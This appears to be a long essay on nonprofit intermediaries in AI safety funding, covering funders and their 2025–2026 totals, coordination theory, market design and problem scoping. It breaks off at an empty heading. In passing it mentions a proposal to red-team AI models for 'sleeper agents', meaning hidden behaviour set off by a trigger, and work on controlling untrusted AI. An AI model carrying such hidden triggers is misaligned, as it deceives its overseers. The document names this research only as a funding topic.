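# Intermediary organisations in AI safety: connecting problems, funders and people

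## Who the intermediaries are and what they connect

Intermediary organisations in AI safety are mostly nonprofits. They mainly connect three groups: funders who want to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, researchers who study those dangers, and implementers, the people or organisations that carry out projects or use their results. Most intermediaries do little research themselves. They look for problems that nobody is working on, turn them into projects, and connect people who could lead those projects with people who could fund them.

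Intermediaries take up problems such as the theft of AI models. Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Every company at the frontier faces this risk, and some of the likely thieves are states. Atlas Computing, a small American nonprofit, has made the security of AI systems the first subject of a programme for people who want to found new organisations. *Incubated Founder*, its advertisement for the programme, says that no existing institution suits the task and that most people who work on catastrophic AI risk lack the necessary experience in information security. Money is less of an obstacle. Atlas wants each founder to finish with a first grant of around $10 million, and it mentions Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, as one to pitch to, though it warns applicants that a place on the programme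 does not guarantee funding. Coefficient Giving is itself looking for founders. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that opened in September 2026, describes "critical, basic problems that no one owns".

### What each side lacks

Funders lack organisations to give to. They usually rely on grantmakers, the people who investigate and recommend grants, and grantmakers can only recommend organisations that exist. Evan Miyazono, Atlas's founder, wrote in *Atlas Computing updates* (2026) that many grantmakers lament the shortage of organisations with the right context, skills and contacts to solve the most important problems. Grantmakers are also in short supply.

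Researchers are in greater supply. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, cites an estimate from Kairos and Constellation, two training and support organisations, that the field will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 but only about 300 fellows for other kinds of work. However, researchers often lack someone to use their work. A method for detecting tampering in a model protects nobody until a company or an agency adopts it, and few researchers can arrange that. Atlas therefore asks its founders to collect statements from decision-makers that the proposed work would change their behaviour, and from experts that it could succeed.

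An implementer with fifteen years in government security work, for example, has a job and a salary, and probably knows no AI safety funders. To move into the field, that person needs a problem defined clearly enough to work on, introductions to funders, and an income until any grant arrives. Atlas offers $150,000 to $250,000 a year for six months to two years, and says its job is to lower the cost of leaving a career and the risk that a good idea never starts.

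### Problems, people, money and places

One way to sort the intermediaries is by what they move between these groups.

In *Field Strategist*, another job advertisement, Atlas Computing places itself between think tanks, which write proposals, and incubators, which back founders. It starts from a risk, works out what organisation the risk calls for, and only then recruits someone to run it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, does the first half of this work when it publishes a project in enough detail for an agency to take on. Its page *Evan Miyazono* lists one such report from August 2025, on "sleeper agents", AI models with hidden behaviour that a trigger can set off. Miyazono's proposal names the US Department of Defense as the implementer, which would set attacking teams against defending ones to find out how reliable American models are.

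Other organisations help people enter the field or start new organisations in it. MATS, which began as a part-time project of Stanford students, places new researchers with experienced mentors. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses. 80,000 Hours reports that these have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full time on AI safety, though some would no doubt have done so without a course. Catalyze Impact works with people who are ready to start an organisation, and has presented 11 new organisations from a single incubation round. One of them, Luthien, is turning research on controlling untrusted AI systems into software that companies can run. Another, Anchor Research, tests whether AI systems stay safe when they run for days or weeks.

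Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles organisations that move money in quite different ways. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors, preferably ones who will give at least $1 million a year. It designs their giving strategies and recommends grants for them to fund. It has also run a pooled fund for the general public, which it is now closing. The fund took $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Manifund is a website where anyone can post a proposal or fund one. It also does regranting, which means giving chosen people budgets to make grants from. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps, and has made more than 150 grants since September 2023 with roughly one full-time member of staff. Lightcone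 Commons, the newest of the four, has a panel of part-time evaluators who advise several funders in the same round.

Some intermediaries are meeting places, either physical or online. Lighthaven is a conference campus in Berkeley, while Constellation and LISA are shared offices in Berkeley and London respectively. LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum are websites where people in the field publish and debate proposals. Much of the remaining contact happens at conferences and private workshops. Miyazono's list of events for the first quarter of 2026 included a private workshop on AI resilience in San Francisco, another in Berkeley on verifying what computing hardware is doing, a retreat in Miami, and a meeting held by the foundation Schmidt Sciences in New Orleans. In February, Miyazono described the rest of the quarter as "pretty light on events".

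Few organisations keep to one of these jobs. BlueDot began as a school and now also makes grants, which totalled about $9.2 million by November 2026, nearly all of it from that year. Lightcone Infrastructure runs both Lighthaven and LessWrong, and its head, Oliver Habryka, launched Lightcone Commons. Halcyon Futures incubates organisations, makes grants and invests as a venture fund. Atlas still does some research. Schmidt Sciences' page *Evan Miyazono* describes a project to build an AI tool that writes and checks formal specifications, which are exact statements of what a piece of software should do.

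### Passive and active grantmaking

The large funders also act as intermediaries, to an extent that depends on how they make grants. In passive grantmaking, a grantmaker judges the proposals that arrive, while in active grantmaking, the grantmaker designs a project and looks for people to run it. Active grantmaking is close to what Atlas does, except that the grantmaker already has the money.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, wanted the US government to become better at detecting and responding to threats from advanced AI. *Building global resilience to AI risks* describes how, as part of that effort, it gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, to study the question and make recommendations. Coefficient Giving works on a larger scale, and its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes helping to create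 organisations that should exist but do not as part of its job. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that will draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Its Project Tailwind lists initiatives that it wants somebody to found, with sums from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient also seeks out other donors who give more than $250,000 a year and is expanding a practice that advises them, which is much the same work as Longview's.

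Active grantmaking requires the grantmaker to know what is missing, and the case for open applications rests on this weakness. EA Funds, a group of charitable funds, started a fund for early-stage work in August 2026. In the announcement, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund's managers expect many of their best grants to be "things we wouldn't have known to solicit". They add that large grants to established organisations depend on the small, early grants that got those organisations started. Both points seem right, but the two methods find different projects, and neither point is an argument against active grantmaking where a gap is already clear, as it is with the theft of model weights.

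### AI resilience and the OpenAI Foundation

Much of what intermediaries now propose is called AI resilience, which usually means society's ability to withstand and recover from harm done by or with AI, as distinct from making the AI itself safe. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders would count, as would a hospital network that survives an AI-assisted attack, but training a model to refuse dangerous requests would not.

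Funders use the term "resilience" differently, which affects who can apply to whom. Founders Pledge treats it as the last of three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a dangerous system from release, response keeps a local disaster from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global disaster from becoming existential. Its list of resilience measures is looser than this definition and includes ways to shut down a dangerous system. The charity argues that resilience is neglected and probably more tractable than prevention, because competition between companies and states makes prevention harder, while resilience can build on existing crisis management. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, uses the term much more broadly. Wojciech Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* defines it as the "ecosystem approach" that society needs to reduce the risks of AI and enjoy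 its benefits, and includes the safety of the models themselves.

Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the Foundation's resilience programme, which has four areas. The first is protection against engineered pandemics, with a preference for defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. The second is computer security, which the programme will fund chiefly for important organisations that cannot afford to spend as much as large companies. The third is model safety, where Zaremba wants independent institutions that can evaluate models. The fourth is research on how AI affects young people. In June 2026 the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. It expects to put $25 billion into resilience and the life sciences together in the years ahead.

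The Foundation can afford this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of its holdings at the end of 2025, a year in which it made about $41 million in grants. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) adds that it has approved $1 billion in commitments over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million. Those totals cover all its programmes. Manifund found on 1 November that the Foundation had still not published a list of the resilience grants it was finalising in June, had no application route for AI safety work, and had publicly named only three members of the resilience team. The Foundation will therefore probably depend on other people to bring it projects. The company's own $1 billion pledge is separate from the Foundation's money. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort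 amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes that pledge as AI tools, training and technical help for operators of essential services.

### How the field grew

In 2017, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI, according to 80,000 Hours. The Long-Term Future Fund started that year as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to decide how to do good. Over its life, the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $43,000. Two larger sources of money appeared in 2019, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds and for years had a single funder, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Much of the early money paid individuals and new groups for a few months of research or a first workshop.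 BlueDot followed in 2022, and Manifund and AISTOF in 2023.

By 2025 the field had more than a thousand full-time workers, and Longview more than doubled the money it directed to AI safety that year. Growth has been faster in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round rose to about $64 million, from $35 million the year before, after Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. Moskovitz's fortune also supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. Lightcone Commons now expects its first round to distribute about $45 million, up from an earlier estimate of $15 million to $25 million. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million in September through the new GTR AI Safety Fund. BlueDot grew from 6 staff to 20 in six months. The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, recorded only $1.2 million in grants in 2025 and closed in August 2026, leaving part of its remaining money to the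 Transformative AI Fund.

### Who pays, and how much

Manifund keeps the fullest public list of funders. The figures below are as of 1 November 2026. They cover giving to AI safety where Manifund could separate it from other causes, and most 2026 figures are plans or estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure, and where money repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B (plan) | Covers all catastrophic risks, not only AI; some goes to BlueDot, which makes grants in turn |
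| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M (estimate) | Manifund's inference from the Foundation's general statements |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M (target) | From a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M (upper limit) | Includes animal welfare and other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not known | $100M (target) | Astralis had raised over $60M of this by August |
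| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Main round only; three smaller rounds still to report |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M (estimate) | First round only; about $2M comes from the Long-Term Future Fund |
| AISTOF | $15M (estimate) | $40M (estimate) | From private communications; some passes through Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M (estimate) | No published total for its 2026 calls |
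| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M (estimate) | Projection from ten months; Coefficient Giving is a major backer |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not known | $10M (estimate) | Beckers's €50M over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M (estimate) | Projection from ten months; includes AISTOF money |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M (estimate) | Roughly what the Long-Term Future Fund had left, much of it also counted under Lightcone Commons |

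The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Double counting barely changes these totals. Even if all the money BlueDot gives away came from Coefficient, that money, the $2.8 million AISTOF had sent through Manifund by November and the Long-Term Future Fund's $2 million for Lightcone Commons would together be less than 1% of the 2026 total. Double counting matters more for small funders, because most of the money in their rows can come from other funders.

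The 2026 total is uncertain mainly because of Coefficient, which accounts for more than half of it. By mid-October, Coefficient's public database showed about $287 million in grants for 2026 from the two relevant funds. The database omits some grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to the research group Redwood Research, and the $10 million for Tsimerman. With these included, the known grants account for a little over half of the planned $1 billion. The rest may be in unpublished grants or still to come, and some of it will go to risks other than AI. A cautious reader would treat the tripling between 2025 and 2026 as an upper estimate of the growth.

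Six of the thirteen funders in the table take general applications: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, under 8% of the total. This understates how open the field is, because Coefficient also invites proposals on particular subjects and has Project Tailwind. But Macroscopic does not answer most of the proposals it receives, and Astralis accepts no unsolicited requests. A newcomer with an unusual project often needs an introduction to get funded, and BlueDot now offers introductions to Coefficient and Longview as part of its grants for new organisations.

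More money may come from the AI companies themselves. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) tied the next wave of funding to AI companies' stock-market listings, and Anthropic has since gone public. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, though nobody yet knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Such funding rises and falls with the industry whose risks it is meant to reduce. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends on AI. Chen asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One reported a 10% estimate from Anthropic's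 model, Claude, and said their own guess would have been higher.

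## How a shared meeting point solves a coordination problem

A founder with a new project has to guess which of these funders is looking for something like it, and each funder has to guess where to find good founders. Founders and funders don't much care where they meet, as long as they pick the same place.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City on a given day if neither person knew the place or time and they could not contact each other. Out of thousands of possible places, more than half of his informal sample chose the information desk at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an option a focal point, and later writers often call it a Schelling point. People converge on it without any agreement because each expects the others to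 choose it.

Two people who choose at random among *n* places meet with probability 1/*n*, or one time in twenty on average if there are twenty places. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither person can guarantee a better chance. To do better, people have to use something that makes one place stand out, such as its name, fame or history.

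### The experiments

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, separated people's own tastes from their guesses about each other. They asked some people to name any flower, colour, number or year. They told others that each had an anonymous partner in the room and should try to give the same answer as that partner. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, reproduces the instructions and the most common answers.

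| Question | Commonest answer, choosing freely | Commonest answer, trying to match | Chance that two people match, choosing freely | Chance that two people match, trying to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose, 35% | Rose, 67% | 16% | 47% |
| Any colour | Blue, 39% | Red, 59% | 27% | 42% |
| Any positive number | 7, 11% | 1, 40% | 3% | 21% |
| Any year | 1971, 8% | 1990, 61% | 2% | 39% |

The last two columns come from squaring the share of each common answer and adding the squares. They are slightly low because they leave out the rare answers.

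The effect is clearest in the question about years. People who chose freely gave many different years, and the most popular, 1971, was plausibly the year many of them were born. Most people who were trying to match wrote 1990, probably the year of the experiment, rather than a year that meant something to them. The effect was smaller for colours, where blue was the favourite but red was the better guess about what a stranger would say.

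The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in 1989 that it is not rational to choose an option because it stands out. In her view, I have a reason to write 1990 only if I expect you to write it, you have a reason only if you expect me to, and the prominence of 1990 gives neither of us a reason to form that expectation. Geurts replies that this standard of rationality is too strict, because real people do not reason forever and it is sensible to allow for that when guessing what they will do. The reply seems sufficient for practical purposes, since anyone who knows that most people pick the prominent option has an ordinary reason to pick it too.

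Ballestero and colleagues repeated the experiment with human subjects and with AI language models. People who were offered a reward for matching did so 31% of the time, averaged over all the questions. Two copies of the same model matched 72% of the time, and pairs of different models matched less often. Similarity helps because similar minds notice the same things. This makes coordination harder for a field that wants to recruit from outside. People who have worked in Berkeley for years will probably agree on where to look for a project or a grant, but a specialist in government security may never have heard of the place they would choose.

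### When each party waits for the others

In the New York problem, both people want to make the trip, but a founder, a funder and a prospective user may each prefer not to commit unless the other two do. If the project is a method for detecting tampering in an AI model, the founder has to leave a job, the funder has to spend weeks investigating the grant, and the prospective user, a company, has to let outsiders try the method on its systems.

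Suppose that each of the three gains 10 if all of them act. Anyone who acts while either of the others holds back loses 3, and anyone who holds back gains and loses nothing. If each of the others acts independently with probability *p*, then both act with probability *p*², and the expected payoff from acting is

10*p*² − 3(1 − *p*²) = 13*p*² − 3.

This is above zero when *p* is greater than the square root of 3/13, or about 0.48. At *p* = 0.4 the expected payoff is about −0.9, so a sensible founder keeps the job. At *p* = 0.7 it is about +3.4, so the founder should resign. The project's value and everyone's preferences are the same in both cases, and the decision changes only because the founder thinks the other two are more likely to join.

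The estimates are also self-reinforcing. Below 0.48, everyone has a reason to hold back, which makes holding back the right choice for the others too. Above 0.48, the same reasoning favours taking part. A good project can therefore stay undone for years even though everyone involved wants it done. But the confidence has to be justified. A founder who takes part believing that *p* is 0.7 when it is really 0.4 will lose 0.9 on average, and even when 0.7 is correct, the other two both turn up only 49% of the time.

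Coordination is harder in larger groups. With one other party, acting is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 0.23. The threshold rises to 0.61 with three others and 0.69 with four. A project that needs a founder, two funders, a regulator and a company is an example of the last case, so each party needs to be fairly confident in the others before acting.

A hub can help even if it doesn't make anyone more willing to act. The calculation assumed that the funder and the user decide independently, but if both respond to the same announcement, they will tend to act or hold back together. In the extreme case, the probability that both act is *p* instead of *p*². The founder's threshold then falls to 0.23, and the expected payoff at *p* = 0.4 rises from −0.9 to +2.2. Conditional pledges, which bind a funder only if others join, instead reduce the loss of 3.

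The example also gives everyone the same payoff, which real projects seldom do. *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options* cites experiments by Crawford and colleagues (2008), which suggest that even slight differences in payoff can disrupt whatever reasoning people use to coordinate. Two funders may both want a common application round, but if each prefers its own form and deadline, they may well end up without one.

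### Being findable, introducing and vouching

People who say that an intermediary "connects" the field may mean that it is the place where everyone looks, that it introduces particular people to each other, or that it vouches for quality. An organisation can do any one of these without the others.

Manifund's website is a meeting point where donors can find a founder's proposal even if Manifund's staff don't know the founder, but the site is of little use unless many donors visit it. BlueDot's introductions to Coefficient Giving and Longview depend instead on BlueDot knowing the people on both sides, and would be just as useful if nobody else had heard of BlueDot. Longview vouches for projects when it recommends grants to its donors, and it can do that privately for a single donor.

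In the worked example, a shared meeting point raises *p* for everyone who uses it or coordinates their decisions, while an introduction raises *p* for one founder, one funder and one user. Vouching helps establish whether the 10 is real. People who confuse these functions make serious mistakes. A founder who takes an introduction for an endorsement may resign too early, and a donor who sees a proposal on a busy website may assume that somebody has checked it.

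The services can also conflict. An organisation that vouches for projects has to turn some away, and those projects then have less reason to come back. A site that lists everything attracts more projects but doesn't help a funder judge which are good. Some organisations will manage both by keeping an open list of projects and a short list of those they vouch for, provided everyone knows which is which.

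### How many contacts a hub saves

The usual argument for a hub is that it reduces the number of links needed between funders and projects. Ten funders and 200 projects make 10 × 200 = 2,000 possible pairs. If everyone deals with one hub instead, they need only 10 + 200 = 210 links, almost 90% fewer.

The saving of 1,790 contacts is an upper bound. Most of the 2,000 pairs would never have talked, because a funder interested in computer security has no reason to talk to a project on cleaner indoor air. If each project suits three funders, only 600 pairs would need to talk without the hub. Funders also still want to examine what they pay for. If each funder looks closely at ten projects that the hub has passed on, that adds 100 conversations to the 210 links with the hub, for a total of 310. The saving is then 290 contacts.

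The saving also disappears quickly when hubs multiply. Three hubs, each linked to every funder and every project, need 630 links before anyone has examined anything, more than the 600 direct conversations they were meant to replace. Even with a single hub, a founder approaches one organisation instead of three funders, but the hub has 210 relationships to look after. At two hours each, that is more than ten weeks of full-time work for one person, which a small nonprofit may not be able to spare in each grant round.

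### Roth's conditions for a working market

Counting contacts doesn't show whether the right people meet, have time to think and can safely be honest. Alvin Roth, an economist who has designed markets for doctors, school places and kidneys, covers these points in *What have we learned from market design?* (2008). He writes that a marketplace has to attract a large enough share of the people who might trade, give them time to consider enough alternatives, and make it safe to take part in a simple and straightforward way.

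Roth's main example is the market for American doctors' first jobs, called residencies. From 1900 hospitals competed for students by hiring ever earlier, until by 1945 some students had jobs almost two years before they graduated. Medical schools then agreed to release no information about students before a set date. This fixed the timing but caused congestion. If a hospital's first choice declined after some thought, its second choice had often taken another job, so hospitals began to make offers that students had to answer at once. The medical associations finally set up a clearinghouse, to which students and hospitals submitted rankings of each other. From 1952 it produced what economists call a stable matching, in which no student and hospital would both prefer each other to the match they got.

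British regions later set up clearinghouses with different rules. Most of the clearinghouses that produced unstable matchings failed. In Newcastle and Birmingham, students and employers agreed on jobs beforehand and then listed only each other. Regions differ in many ways, but Kagel and Roth (2000) compared Newcastle's rules with Edinburgh's stable ones in a laboratory experiment and found that the rules alone were enough to produce the failure.

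A hub in AI safety can fail on any of the three conditions. Participation could fail because the funders that take general applications give only a small part of the field's money. A hub that gathered only those funders would have many projects but little money, so the large funders would have to join too, and they have the least need to. A funder that can settle a large grant in under two weeks by direct conversation may see little reason to wait for a common round. If the largest grants go to established groups before a round opens, the round is left with whatever remains, as the Newcastle clearinghouse was.

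In *Market design and maintenance*, Roth describes congestion as the result of having many possible transactions and limited time to identify, evaluate and complete them. A round with two hundred proposals and a handful of part-time evaluators fits that description. A longer round gives the evaluators more time, but a founder with another job offer may not be able to wait that long.

The condition that hubs most often neglect is probably safety, meaning that people can reveal their plans and preferences without being worse off for it. A security specialist thinking of leaving a government post may not want their employer to know. A founder who admits that half the budget would be enough may well get only half, and a funder who admits to being willing to pay for everything may find that nobody else offers to pay. The American clearinghouse was built to remove this kind of worry. In a simplified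 version of that market, students can do no better than to state their true preferences. An ordinary grant application offers no such assurance, so a hub has to earn trust in other ways, such as keeping inquiries confidential and letting founders choose which funders see their names.

### How an organisation becomes focal

People chose Grand Central for practical reasons before it became a symbolic meeting point. In an interview with the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Schelling explained that he was teaching at Yale when he first asked his question, and that many of the respondents were students. Most students in New England then attended single-sex colleges, and couples often met in New York, where their trains all came into Grand Central. When Schelling asked students the same question decades later, they almost never chose Grand Central.

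An organisation becomes focal in much the same way. It first has to offer something people want for its own sake, such as money, good events or a website worth reading. It then has to keep offering it at predictable times, for long enough that founders and funders expect to find each other there. It also has to be recognisably unique. Geurts, following Schelling, describes finding a focal point as a search for a uniquely identifying attribute that everyone is likely to notice. An organisation known as "the conference campus in Berkeley" has such an attribute, unlike one known only as "a nonprofit that connects people in AI safety".

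An organisation cannot make itself a Schelling point by announcing that it is one. The announcement is a claim about what other people expect, and any rival can make the same claim. A founder who hears it from five organisations still has to choose among them. Announcements do work when the speaker controls the place and has no competitors. The "meeting point" sign in an airport works because only the airport can put it up and every traveller can assume that the others have seen it. The equivalent in AI safety would be a joint statement by several large funders that they will read every proposal submitted in one place by a certain date, which would be much more convincing than a statement from the hub alone.

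A hub could borrow the design of Mehta and colleagues to find out whether it has become the field's meeting point. It would ask founders, funders and prospective users, separately, where they expect the other two groups to look for a project. If most answers agree, the field has a focal point, though it may be a bad one, and converging on a bad one does harm of its own. If only the people who already work in the field agree, the hub has not yet reached the people it most needs.

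### Backbone organisations in other fields

Most evidence on real hubs comes from other fields. In 2011 John Kania and Mark Kramer gave the name "collective impact" to an approach in which organisations from different sectors commit to a common agenda on one social problem and a "backbone" organisation coordinates them. *When Collective Impact Has an Impact* (Stachowiak, Akey and colleagues, 2018) studied 25 of these initiatives in the United States and Canada, on problems such as homelessness, teenage pregnancy and polluted rivers.

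Of the 25 initiatives studied, 20 could show a measurable change in the people or places they were trying to help. This is not a success rate for the approach, because the researchers chose the 25 from more than 200 nominations and took only initiatives that had run for more than three years and had clearly put at least two parts of the model into practice.

The researchers visited eight of the initiatives to find out whether they had caused the changes, and compared each initiative's own account with rival explanations. They found strong evidence of a contribution and no plausible alternative in three cases: a river clean-up in Virginia, a campaign against teenage pregnancy in Milwaukee and a programme for homeless people in Los Angeles. They judged the other five initiatives necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" looks too strong for at least one of these, because the researchers concede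 that the public health methods used in San Diego could have reduced childhood obesity without the collective approach. In the case of a Massachusetts coalition against teenage drug use, state and national trends accounted for about 80% of the variation in the decline.

All eight sites were chosen partly because they had a verified change and a believable link between their work and that change, so finding no contribution would have been surprising. The researchers had originally planned to look closely at two initiatives that had applied the model well with varying success. They visited two other successful sites instead, because they thought any lack of change was most likely due to lack of time. Most of the evidence came from insiders. The Collective Impact Forum, which exists to support the approach, commissioned the work, though the contract left the methods to the researchers.

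All 25 initiatives in the study had a hub, so it offers limited evidence about the effect of having one. It does allow a comparison of 19 mature backbones with 6 less developed ones, and the two groups had similar results on the outcomes closest to the theory. Collaboration had increased at 89% of the sites with mature backbones and at all six of the others, and partnerships had improved at 84% and 83%. Communication had improved at eight of the 19 and at none of the six. If maturity made no difference, chance alone would leave all six without improvement about one time in fourteen.

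Besides giving people a place to look, these backbone organisations in the more developed initiatives sent staff to working-group meetings, helped write the agendas and followed up with partners in between. In Los Angeles, a group of funders issued a single request for proposals. Stachowiak and colleagues write that the strongest backbones "built networks, rather than taking over the role of leading change". Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Does Collective Impact Really Make an Impact?* similarly describes an approach that can support, and sometimes prompt, other efforts without directly driving the change. This work requires staff, and the sites reported that money for backbones was scarce and mostly short-term.

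The five initiatives without a measurable change fit the theory a little better. Two of them had competitors working on the same problem, which made it hard to keep partners engaged, as one would expect when people cannot tell which hub others will choose. The five had also put less of the model into practice, scoring 2.1 out of 3 on average against 2.6 for the eight that the researchers visited. But they had been running for only five to eight years, against an average of 14 for the eight, and the study cannot separate the effect of age from that of poor coordination. BlueDot, Manifund and AISTOF are all younger than the youngest of the five.

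## Finding a problem and scoping it until someone can take it on

A meeting place is of little use until founders and funders have projects to discuss. A worry such as "AI will make cyberattacks worse" is too vague for anyone to estimate a budget or say who should lead the work. Scoping turns it into a plan with users, milestones, a budget and a description of its leader. Usually, someone first lists problems and discards most of them, then finds out whom the rest affect, designs something that would help, tests the design on experts and intended users, estimates the budget, and finally describes the person who should lead the work. Miyazono describes Atlas Computing's job in much the same way, and considers it finished when a skilled leader with enough resources has decided to work on the problem full time.

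### How Atlas Computing came to start from problems

Atlas Computing itself began with a solution. It formed in October 2023, had two staff and raised nearly $1 million, mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and from Protocol Labs, a technology company where Miyazono had worked. It wanted to promote an approach often called provable safety, in which a user specifies what an AI system's output must and must not do. An AI system then produces a candidate output and evidence that it meets the specification, and conventional software without machine learning checks the evidence. The approach came from Safeguarded AI, a programme that the researcher David Dalrymple was directing at ARIA, a British government research agency that did not fund Atlas.

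Atlas then looked for places to apply the approach and chose formal verification and biochemistry. Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. In biochemistry, Atlas hoped to run a competition to predict which molecules are toxic. In February 2024 Miyazono reported that individuals at Amazon, the National Security Agency and several other organisations supported using AI for verification, but that too few people seemed to have the skills. The toxicity competition still needed both money and a leader. Atlas had picked these projects because they suited its method, so they were not necessarily the most urgent problems it could have worked on.

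In August 2025 Atlas Computing announced a new strategy of listing the most important neglected problems related to powerful AI, with possible solutions and the skills each would need. It was open to a start-up, an AI company, a nonprofit, a think tank or a government solving them. By February 2026, Miyazono told supporters, Atlas had a broad list covering several kinds of risk, a separate list of about 20 challenges in cybersecurity, and a draft budget that it was showing to funders. It planned to hire three to seven "field strategists" that year, who would each map a field, scope a missing project and recruit its leader.

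Atlas may not have had the money for this. Open Collective's *Atlas Computing*, a public ledger, showed in April 2026 that Atlas had raised $2.07 million over its life and had $167,000 left. Three strategists at the bottom of the advertised salary range would cost $420,000 a year, almost exactly the ledger's estimated annual budget for the whole organisation. Atlas became a nonprofit in its own right in 2025 and may have money that the ledger doesn't cover, but in February Miyazono was still raising funds for the plan.

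### Listing problems and choosing between them

Atlas Computing's *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks* describes starting by asking experts which neglected problems societies will have to solve if AI keeps getting more capable. Making this list is easy, because any group of specialists can produce dozens of answers, but a small organisation can work on perhaps three.

To choose between them, many people in effective altruism use a formula that 80,000 Hours popularised. It divides the value of working on a problem into three ratios:

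- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying the three cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. The table applies the formula to two invented problems, one large and well funded, the other smaller and almost ignored.

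| | Protecting hospital networks from AI-assisted attacks | Detecting tampering in AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided by solving 1% of the problem | $500 million | $100 million |
| Share solved by a 1% increase in resources | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Current spending per year | $200 million | $2 million |
| Increase in resources from an extra $1 million | 0.5% | 50% |
| Share solved by an extra $1 million | 0.025% | 1% |
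| Harm avoided by an extra $1 million | $12.5 million | $100 million |

The hospital problem is five times as important and two and a half times as tractable as the problem in the other column. The extra million still does eight times as much good on the other problem, only because that problem is a hundred times as neglected.

That advantage would not last if other funders read the same table and raised spending on tampering to $20 million a year. An extra $1 million would then be an increase of only 5%. With the other ratios unchanged, it would avoid $10 million of harm, and the hospitals would become the better choice. Making a large grant also reduces the advantage. A common assumption about diminishing returns is that each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. Under that assumption, a $10 million grant avoids about $36 of harm per dollar if it goes to tampering and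 about $12 if it goes to hospitals, so the ratio between them falls from eight to three.

The estimate of tractability is usually the least reliable of the three. Spending is often on record, and people can at least argue about the size of a harm, but the share of a problem that more money would solve is mostly a guess when nobody has tried to solve it. If the true figure for tampering were 0.0025% instead of 0.02%, the two problems would tie. Neglect may be a reason to lower the guess, since capable people may have looked at the problem and given up.

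The formula also fails for problems that nobody is spending money on, which are the ones intermediaries say they care about most. Any new money is an infinite percentage increase, so neglectedness is undefined. The formula can still justify a closer look at such a problem, but the scoper then has to estimate directly what a particular team could achieve with a particular budget. Returns may also rise at first, because half a team with half the necessary equipment may achieve nothing.

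### What people mean by "tractable"

When security engineers call a problem tractable, they usually mean that a technical solution exists or that someone could find one. Recruiters mean that a team able to build the solution would take the job, and fundraisers may mean only that donors like the idea.

Tractability in the formula depends on both the engineer and the recruiter being right. Atlas's early work on verification shows how one can be right when the other is not, because the technical case had persuaded people in several agencies but specialists were still scarce. More money would have helped only as fast as specialists could be trained or hired away from other jobs. Conversely, a field may have plenty of capable people willing to take paid work on something that cannot be done.

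A project's appeal to donors affects how likely the money is to arrive, and so whether a plan is worth a strategist's time, but it does not change what the money would achieve. Whether that appeal is also evidence of the project's merit is a separate question. If a scoper gives a plan a single score for "tractability", a funder's enthusiasm can easily hide the fact that nobody qualified wants the job. It is safer to estimate separately what the money would achieve, how likely it is to arrive, and how likely a qualified person is to take the job.

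### A shortlist of security problems

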